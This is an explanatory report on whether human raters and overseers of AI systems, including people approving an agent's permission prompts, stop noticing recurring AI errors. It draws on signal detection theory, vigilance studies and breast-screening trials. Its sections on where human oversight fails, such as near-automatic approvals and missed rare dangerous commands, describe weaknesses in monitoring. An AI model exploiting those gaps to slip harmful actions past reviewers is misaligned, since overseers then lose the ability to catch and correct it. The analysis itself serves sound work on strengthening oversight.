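# Do human raters and overseers stop noticing recurring AI errors?

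## What raters and overseers do, and what losing sensitivity means

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. Raters label, score or compare outputs, while overseers review or approve a system's outputs and actions, before or after they take effect. Both see the same types of errors many times, such as invented citations or unsafe commands, because a model that makes a mistake in one conversation tends to make it in others. The question is whether repeated exposure makes people miss or excuse flaws that they would have caught at the start.

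A rater scoring answers to research questions might, in her first week, mark an answer down because it cites a journal article that does not exist. Some months later, she might accept an answer containing the two-hundredth invented reference she has come across. She may be tired, or she may have stopped looking references up. She may have suspected that the article was invented but no longer thought her suspicion strong enough to act on. Perhaps she knew it was invented and decided it didn't matter because models do this so often. Or she may not have changed at all, and a newer model may be inventing more plausible references. These explanations call for different remedies, but they all lead to the same score.

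### Three kinds of work

Preference annotators supply the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training language models on human judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the process in four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

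A typical comparison is very small. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and that preference is all that the reward model learns from the exchange. The usual formula for this learning is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

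P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Because only the difference between scores matters, comparing two answers that both contain an invented citation teaches the reward model nothing about invented citations. The more often a model makes a mistake, the more often both answers will contain it. Some developers therefore use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a rater scores one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for training in domains where answers can't be checked automatically.

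Red-teamers try to provoke failures. *Code Red!* (2025) describes an early large exercise by Ganguli and colleagues in which 324 people talked with several dialogue models and tried to draw offensive or harmful replies from them. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and they reported whether their own attacks had succeeded. A red-teamer whose sense of harm had dulled would under-report successful attacks. Programs now run many of the attacks, and one practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described red teaming as using one language model to attack another. People still read the results, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) points out that these readers face much the same exposure as people who write the attacks by hand.

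Reviewers check finished outputs or approve the actions of an agent, an AI system that runs commands and uses other software to carry out tasks. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automated classifier now makes most of these approval decisions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The user decides when the agent asks directly, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

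Developers also use human judgement to build safety classifiers and evaluation benchmarks, but they seldom show how reliable it is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between annotators. Even good agreement at the start would not show how the same people judge after months of work.

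### Two ways to catch fewer flaws

Suppose a reviewer used to catch 80% of flawed outputs and now catches 60%. These figures alone do not show that she has become worse at seeing the flaw, because she may instead have become less willing to report it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studies of perception, separates these two explanations.

The theory supposes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which varies from item to item. Flawed outputs produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound outputs look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Her hit rate (H) is the share of flawed items that she flags, and her false-alarm rate (F) is the share of sound items that she flags by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection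 theory measures*, give formulas that turn these two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the reviewer's average impressions of flawed and sound items. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that she leans towards letting things pass.

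The table shows one reviewer's results on 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain the flaw. She starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The other two rows show different ways her hit rate could fall to 60%.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 890 |
| More cautious about flagging | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 933 |
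| Less able to tell flawed from sound | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 870 |

The cautious reviewer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones as well as she ever could, but she demands more evidence before she flags one. In the bottom row, her ability to tell them apart has declined. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so only the false alarms distinguish them. Overall accuracy is misleading here because it rises for the cautious reviewer even though she misses 40 flaws instead of 20. Most outputs are sound, and she now leaves nearly all of those alone.

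In the bottom row, c rises from 0.22 to 0.51 even though her false-alarm rate is unchanged, because c is measured from the midpoint between the sound and flawed items. Her cut-off has not moved relative to the sound items, but the flawed items now look more like the sound ones to her. This shifts the midpoint towards the sound items and leaves the cut-off further above it. If d′ had fallen to 1.53 while c stayed at 0.22, her hit rate would have dropped only to about 71%, and her false-alarm rate would have risen to about 16%.

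Whether people have lost sensitivity or changed their criterion matters in practice. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items later in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in the criterion, and that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. In the 1940s, different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different cut-offs. Radiologists then learned to go through all the images with a lenient cut-off and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one.

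The method is less reliable for overseers who raise few false alarms. According to *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), people raise fewer false alarms when they become more reluctant to flag problems and more when they lose sensitivity, so the direction of change normally distinguishes the two. If false alarms are close to zero from the start, however, they can't fall much further, and the two become indistinguishable. People who approve an agent's actions are close to that point. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so if nearly all the commands are safe, users can be wrongly refusing at most about 3% of the safe ones. The approval rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users catch, since 97% is compatible with catching all of them or none.

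The formulas fully separate ability from caution only if raters' impressions of flawed and sound items follow bell curves with the same spread, and a record of flags alone cannot confirm this. A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite. One common correction adds half a case to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and one case to the total number of flawed items and to the total number of sound items.

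Preference annotators choose between two answers, so they have no cut-off to move. If only one answer contains the flaw and the two are otherwise alike, the reviewer in the table would pick the sound one about 93% of the time with a d′ of 2.12 and about 86% of the time with a d′ of 1.53. Real pairs are rarely alike in everything else, though, so the choice also depends on how much weight the annotator gives the flaw.

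### Habituation and what resembles it

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. It is one possible explanation for the rater and her two-hundredth citation, and it makes fairly specific predictions. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) describes the ten characteristics on which researchers agree. The response declines with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off. It recovers at least partly when the stimulus is absent for a time. After several rounds of decline and recovery, the decline comes faster. The response also weakens faster when the stimulus is frequent or faint than when it is rare or intense. The decline is specific to the repeated stimulus, so a new one can still draw a full response. An unfamiliar stimulus in the middle of the series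 can also revive the response to the old one.

Much of the evidence behind this list comes from reflexes, such as the startle response in rats. Flagging a citation is a deliberate judgement, which may not habituate the way a reflex does, but the marks are still good tests for habituation in raters. A rater who has habituated to invented citations should catch more of them after two weeks on other work, and she should still react to a flaw she has rarely seen, such as a command that deletes a user's files.

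Fatigue fails the second of these tests, since a tired rater overlooks the deleted files too. Perceptual adaptation is a change in how things look after long exposure to one kind of thing. Someone who has read padded machine prose for months may find it normal and find a terse human paragraph abrupt, so their judgements of both sound and flawed items shift. A change in criterion doesn't affect perception, and sometimes a few words are enough to cause it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

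A changed standard is harder to deal with. The rater once counted a citation of a real article with the wrong year as flawed, and now she considers it close enough. Her idea of a flaw has changed, not her level of caution. Counting hits and false alarms requires an answer key, and someone must have the authority to write it. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for a system's designers, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority of their own because they represent the public. Designers can overrule a stand-in whose standard has drifted. If a representative panel gradually becomes more tolerant of rude language, it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong. Invented citations are an easier case because whether an article exists is a matter of fact.

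Tracking time within a session, number of repetitions and calendar time separately helps to distinguish these explanations. Fatigue and the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections during a long watch, develop over minutes within a session. Habituation develops as the flaw is repeated. Standards can change over weeks or months, but so can the model, the instructions and the workforce. Session time and repetitions usually increase together, because a rater in her third hour has also seen more invented citations than she had in her first. To separate their effects, one would compare people who worked equally long but encountered the flaw at different rates.

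Habituation happens on more than one timescale. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed people computer security warnings over five days while tracking their eyes and scanning their brains. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and from day to day, with a partial recovery overnight. The theory that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate would explain both declines. Recent exposures weaken the response for a short while. Over the longer run, the surroundings come to predict the stimulus, so the response is already weaker when the next session begins in the same place. For a rater, the surroundings would be the annotation screen they see every day.

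Preference datasets are poorly suited to testing any of this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that these datasets often include timestamps, less reliably include rater identities, and usually don't record what a rater had seen before or how long she had been working. An analyst can often see that labels changed between March and June, but not how many invented citations each rater had read by then.

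### Failing to notice and ceasing to penalise

A rater can pass a flawed answer because she didn't notice the flaw, or because she noticed it and tolerated it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions may change what raters "notice, tolerate, reward, or reject", though they offer this as a hypothesis and have no rater data of their own. Listing noticing and tolerating separately is useful because the two require different evidence.

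In the study of security warnings, brain responses in visual areas weakened with repetition. Vance and colleagues conclude that users not only disregard familiar warnings but may also fail to notice when a warning is new. The researchers also distinguish habituation, which happens at the stage of attention and without awareness, from habit, which is a learned action triggered by a cue, such as clicking "approve" when a box appears. An overseer could have a habit of approving and still read every box, at least for a while.

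A rater who tolerates an error notices it but gives it little weight. Suppose one answer explains a medical question clearly but cites an invented article, and the other is muddled but cites nothing. A rater who picks the clear answer may have missed the invented citation or may have decided that clarity mattered more, and the reward model receives the same label either way. In signal detection terms, tolerance can look like a raised criterion or even lost sensitivity, although the rater could point to the flaw if asked.

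To tell whether raters have stopped noticing invented citations or stopped penalising them, one has to ask them to mark every citation as real or invented before they give an overall score. If the marks become less accurate, that suggests the raters are noticing less. If the marks stay accurate while scores for flawed answers gradually rise, the raters have stopped penalising errors they still notice. In that case, practice at spotting invented citations would do little to help, and the raters need a clear rule about how much an invented citation should lower the score.

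## Detection over the course of a working session

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. Although they were trained and motivated, they missed more signals the longer a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments, published in 1948, established this decline, now called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists still disagree about whether people stop seeing the signals or stop reporting them.

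### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped a double step, and the participant had to report each jump. About 1% of the movements were signals, and each was over within a second.

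Detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written for the study of tank crews. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent the decline. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, reports that when two people took turns, half an hour on and half an hour off, performance stayed roughly level. It also held up for two hours when people heard over a loudspeaker, after every signal, whether they had caught or missed it. Urging people to pay attention helped much less. Mackworth told some of them that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, and to be especially alert while it was there. Their performance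 declined as much as everyone else's. When people were telephoned an hour into the watch and asked to try harder, their performance recovered, but only for about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, classify the call, like the rest breaks, as an interruption.

Another team changed the task by giving people a second key to press for every ordinary step, so that they were never idle, but detections still fell. Raters also respond to every item, so keeping busy may not protect them. How long the signal stays visible seems to matter more. Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report the occasional odd-sized one. Detections declined when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch 20 dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they responded, and they were as quick at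 the end as at the start. Mackworth's radar simulation is an exception, since its signals lasted four seconds and people still got worse. Broadbent attributed this to their having to search a whole screen, which meant they could look at any one spot for only part of the time. An invented citation stays on the page, but raters may face a similar search problem when it is one line in a very long answer.

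### Seeing less or reporting less

Mackworth counted detections, which can fall either because people see less or because they demand more evidence before reporting a signal. In 1963 two teams used signal detection theory to separate these explanations, and they disagreed. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion for reporting a signal became stricter while d′, the measure of sensitivity, stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. They used a clock whose hand moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and they saw the same fall in a forced-choice version, where a stricter criterion can't lower anyone's score. Broadbent and Gregory's study was weaker because detections hadn't declined in the first place. But in a 1965 experiment, with slightly brighter flashes hidden among ordinary ones, they again found no fall in d′.

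In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by type of task and found that sensitivity fell only when events came at intervals of 2.5 seconds or less and people had to judge each one against a standard held in memory. He then tested this with sounds. Some participants listened for a tone inside bursts of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if everyone had become more cautious, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group doing the loudness task at the faster rate.

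See and colleagues (1995) found that the loss was much more widespread. They pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the session to the last by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71. The table gives the averages by type of task, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce them, with the number of conditions in brackets. A positive figure means that sensitivity fell.

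| What people compared | Event rate | Sensory signals, such as brightness | Symbols, such as digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things present together | Slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Things present together | Fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| An item with a remembered standard | Slow | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| An item with a remembered standard | Fast | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Only the bottom row should show a loss under Parasuraman's rule. Reading AI outputs belongs in the right-hand column, where the evidence is weakest because only four conditions used symbols at a slow rate, and their results conflict.

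Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses were not real. People in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate has almost no room to fall. Suppose a reviewer has a true d′ of 4 and sees 100 flawed and 200 sound outputs in each half of her session. She catches 80 flaws in the first half and 60 in the second, only because she has become more reluctant to flag outputs. She will probably raise no false alarms in either half. With the usual half-case correction, her measured d′ falls from 3.64 to 3.06, even though she can still tell flawed outputs from sound ones equally well.

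To get round the problem, the three researchers included non-targets that were easy to mistake for targets. Participants watched a stream of words and reported any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, and these lures were as common as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer declined.

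Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected sharply to this argument, saying that Thomson and his co-authors had misread earlier research and relied on an unusual task. Hancock, Szalma and colleagues, in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, later ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 people and reproduced the result, but only with some measures of sensitivity. Some sensitivity measures are unreliable here. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which a popular one, A′, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity had not changed.

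Inattention can also make a reviewer's sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, but late in the day she daydreams and passes a quarter of all outputs unread. Her hit rate drops to 60% and her false-alarm rate to 7.5%. Her sensitivity (d′) appears to fall from 2.12 to 1.69 and her criterion to rise from 0.22 to 0.59, although neither has changed for the outputs she reads. She needs a way to stay on task, and training her to recognise flaws would not address the problem.

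Researchers can separate lapses from lost sensitivity by varying how obvious the signal is. Lost sensitivity mainly affects borderline cases, while lapses of attention also make people miss obvious ones. The first study to use this method found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger test, in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute. The pace and the visual noise were meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The criterion became stricter and lapses increased, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The paper also reanalyses data from an earlier study and attributes the apparent loss of sensitivity in that study to a badly specified model.

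The reviews published in 2025 mostly favour caution and inattention as causes of the decline. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the later studies of this kind support only a stricter criterion and lapses as robust causes. Skinner and Giesbrecht think most existing tasks can't settle the question, and propose one in which people must notice images that stay on screen slightly too long. Detections on that task drop within three minutes, so researchers could repeat the decline many times in a session. They could also encourage enough false alarms to measure it properly. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects and lapses can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they don't think this shows that sensitivity never falls. They want Parasuraman's classification redone with better measures. For now, a stricter criterion is the best-supported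 explanation, followed by lapses, and a real loss of sensitivity remains possible in fast and demanding tasks.

### A million mammograms

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers looking for signals that mean nothing to them. The strongest evidence against applying it to skilled work comes from breast screening in England, where two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches, typically of about 35 women. If readers become less vigilant during a batch, and both read it in the same order, then both will be less vigilant when they examine the women at the end.

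Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reversing the order for one reader would improve cancer detection. The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and about 1.2 million women, and was planned to be large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. For each batch, software randomly assigned the second reader to the same order as the first or the opposite order. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. Recall rates were also similar, at 4.14% and 4.17%.

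Reversing the order could have failed for reasons unrelated to vigilance, so the researchers also looked at individual readers. The odds that a reader would detect a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). A 10% fall, like the one on Mackworth's clock, would lie outside that range. Over the same 40 cases, the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers were finding about as many cancers with fewer false alarms.

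Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decline might have shown up later. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, went back to the trial data and joined consecutive batches unless the reader had paused for at least 20 minutes. They could then follow readers through up to 200 cases, or about two hours' work at the median pace. They also counted as missed any cancer that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of a clear result. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. The hit rate did not change significantly. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

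Readers sometimes put difficult cases aside, and those who work long sessions may differ from those who don't. The researchers therefore left out cases read out of order, and they found the same fall in recalls whatever the length of the session. Recalls also fell whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women at each end of the batch can't explain the fall.

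The result for cancers is less certain than that for false alarms. In the researchers' model, the detection rate falls from 0.71% of women near the start of a session to 0.64% at the 200th woman, a relative drop of about 9%. The uncertainty range runs from a drop of about a fifth to a small rise. If a break is defined as ten minutes instead of 20, the estimated detection rate rises slightly over the session. The data therefore don't consistently show a decline, but they can't rule out a modest one after two hours.

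English readers could become stricter with little harm because they started out lenient. They recalled between six and seven women for every cancer they found, so many of the women they stopped recalling would have shown only faint signs. Norwegian radiologists seem to have had less scope to become stricter safely. In a study of 610,104 women, their false-positive recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the cancers they detected also fell by 5%. That study was observational, and the radiologists may have postponed difficult cases. Even so, the same change in criterion can be nearly harmless in one place and lead readers to miss some cancers in another.

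### How AI review compares

None of these experiments involved AI outputs, so any comparison has to rest on features of the work. For most raters, event rate favours the screening result, because Parasuraman found lost sensitivity at 24 or more events a minute and nobody can compare two long answers that fast. But a reviewer who skims 30 references in a minute is judging them as fast as his faster group judged events.

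Raters who control their own pace are also more likely to match the screening result. Mammogram readers could take as long as they needed on each case, and the 2024 analysis gives this as one likely reason their results differed from the laboratory's. It cites a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace and showed little sign of a decline under low or medium workloads, but did decline under a high one. A quota or payment per item could have a similar effect on raters. An overseer watching an agent in real time has even less control, because commands scroll past at the agent's speed, much as the clock set the speed of the pointer.

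Expertise may help AI reviewers keep detecting errors through a session. Breast-screening readers in England each examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can sometimes tell that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second. That may be why the readers could work a quarter faster without a clear drop in performance. The National Academies' review describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and then showed no decline. A specialist who reviews answers in her own field may benefit in the same way, while a newly recruited annotator is closer to Mackworth's volunteers. But even an experienced rater will miss a convincing invented citation if she saves time by not looking references up, because it looks exactly like a real one.

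The laboratory result is more likely to apply when raters have to work from memory. A rater who has to remember where the developer draws the line between blunt and rude is like Parasuraman's listeners, who had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Checking a quotation against the source in the next window, or scoring an answer with the rubric on the screen, puts much less strain on memory. Parasuraman's rule suggests that memory load does no harm at a slow pace, but in See and colleagues' analysis, the three slow conditions that used symbols and a remembered standard showed an average loss of 0.78. Three conditions are too little evidence to rely on in either direction.

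Limited feedback is another, weaker reason to expect AI raters and overseers to perform like laboratory volunteers. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they were told immediately about every hit and miss. A rater who accepts an invented citation may never learn of the mistake, and an overseer who approves a dangerous command finds out only if something visibly breaks. But mammogram readers don't learn immediately that they have missed a cancer either, and their performance held up well with annual test sets, audits and reviews of cancers found between screenings.

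Reviewers of AI work will therefore most likely come to need more evidence before they flag an error as a session goes on. Lapses are more of a risk when the work is fast or out of the reviewer's control. How much harm the stricter criterion does depends on how readily the reviewer flagged errors at the start. A rater who marks down every doubtful reference can start flagging fewer and lose mostly false alarms, as the English readers did. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so they have few false alarms to lose. If they become more reluctant to refuse during a session, much of what they lose will be refusals of dangerous commands.

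## Rare flaws and shifting standards

Developers work on the flaws they know about, so an error that appears in one in five of the answers people check this year may appear in one in a hundred next year. Signals were also rare in Mackworth's clock experiment, but his volunteers had to watch for a long time, so his results don't isolate the effect of rarity. Later experimenters kept the task the same and changed only how often the target appeared. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them in some experiments and began to report targets that weren't there in others. Whether people find out about their mistakes seems to explain much of the difference.

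### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for a target in cluttered pictures similar to airport security X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list other searches that show it, including those for letters, driving hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms.

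Wolfe and other colleagues then had people look for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. The miss rate rose considerably when the prevalence of weapons fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, attribute this mainly to people adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon.

Later studies mostly agree. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was stricter when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. They found no sign that professional searchers shifted less than novices. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but is unlikely to be zero.

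Becoming stricter can be a sensible response to rarity. Take the reviewer from the first section, who had a d′ of 2.12, and suppose that she wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss no worse than a false alarm. If p is the prevalence, signal detection theory gives her best criterion as:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

| Prevalence | Best criterion (c) | Flawed items caught | Sound items flagged |
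|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.04 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.17 | 13% | 0.06% |

At 1% prevalence, this reviewer makes about nine mistakes per 1,000 outputs, nearly all of them misses. If she had left her criterion at zero, she would have made about 145, mostly false alarms. If she had flagged nothing, she would have made only ten. Real people may not follow the formula this closely, but a developer who rewards raters for overall accuracy pushes them toward it. The formula is a poor guide when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a command that deletes a user's files.

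Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence. They concluded that a change in criterion alone could not explain their results, and proposed that prevalence affects both how much evidence a person demands about each item and how long she searches before giving up. A rater who checked all 30 references when invented ones were common might stop after ten when they are rare. If the 25th is invented, she will miss it however suspicious she is of the references she reads.

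### Hasty answers

People may see many of the rare targets but answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) with 20 people who searched for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Nobody received feedback, but a message before each set of trials described target prevalence as high, medium or low.

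| Pictures containing a tool | Misses without a correction key | Misses with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections were counted, people with the correction key missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, about as many as people without it. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of these tools but pressed the wrong key because they had got so used to answering "no".

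Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They had also tried penalising people for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed fairly high. The penalties did not persuade Fleck and Mitroff, because watching one's own speed is a second task, and some people may have waited before starting to search instead of searching for longer. Lyu and colleagues later objected that slips of the finger, if they were the cause, should appear whenever "no" becomes the usual answer, yet people who began the experiment without feedback kept reporting the most obvious targets when those became rare.

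Slips probably explain some misses in fast work but few in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their volunteers averaged under three seconds a picture. A rater who spends five minutes on an answer is unlikely to approve it by pressing the wrong key. Someone clicking through an agent's permission prompts could easily approve one by mistake, and noticing a second later won't help if the command can't be undone.

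### Rare types among common ones

Laboratory studies rarely test targets that appear less than 1% of the time, because participants would have to view thousands of pictures to see a handful of targets. A phone game called Airport Scanner, in which players look for banned items in X-rayed luggage, provided enough data to study rarer targets, with about 200 million trials. Of the game's 78 kinds of banned item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

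*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. Detection therefore falls by about as many percentage points when frequency drops from 1% to 0.1% as when it drops from 10% to 1%.

These players had plenty to find, because other banned items appeared far more often. An AI reviewer may be in the same position. She might flag a tenth of the outputs she reads, mostly for padding or factual errors, and still be poorly prepared to notice the one in 2,000 that contains a dangerous command. Missing such rare outputs would barely lower her overall hit rate.

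### When the category widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that rarity could have the opposite effect. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue, without telling them whether they were right. For half of the students, the dots came equally from the two halves of the colour range throughout. For the others, the share from the blue half was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the judgements of those who saw a steady mix did not change.

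The researchers then tried to stop it happening:

- They told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common.
- They told others to judge each colour the same way if it came up again.
- They gave a further group this instruction and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent people.

The category widened every time. The estimated effect was smaller for the students who had a chance at the bonus, but still clear. The effect also appeared when blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually. Daniel Gilbert, a co-author, said in a Harvard news release republished by Medical Xpress (2018) that being aware of the problem is not enough to prevent it.

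The dot experiments were small, with 21 to 91 students each, but the same effect appeared in judgements of things other than colour. In another study, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see faces they had previously considered harmless as threatening. In the experiment closest to an AI rater's work, people acting as members of an ethics board read 240 research proposals and decided whether each study should go ahead. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

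One explanation is that people judge each item against the others they have seen recently. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, describes range-frequency theory, in which a judgement depends on where an item lies between the extremes and how it ranks among the other items. A curt reply seems fairly mild in a batch of insults, but if most of the insults are removed, it becomes one of the rudest replies left. In later work, Levari made the remaining examples of the rare category more extreme so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and this reduced or removed the effect. But Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the theory explains everything, because researchers have found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

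### What people learn about their mistakes

Lyu and colleagues, whose team included both Levari and Wolfe, thought feedback might explain the conflict. They showed people blue and purple dots, with 50% from the blue half of the range in the first 200 trials and 10% in the next 400. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without. When blue became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more dots blue if they weren't. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either condition.

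They suggest that people try to keep their performance steady, and that feedback changes what they can monitor. Suppose the reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reads 100 outputs, half of them flawed. She flags 45 and makes 15 mistakes: ten misses and five false alarms. If only ten of the 100 are flawed and she judges as before, she makes two misses and nine false alarms. With feedback, she learns mostly that she is flagging too much, and she becomes stricter about what she flags. Without feedback, she sees only that she now flags 17 outputs instead of 45. She may suspect that she has become careless and start flagging borderline cases to compensate.

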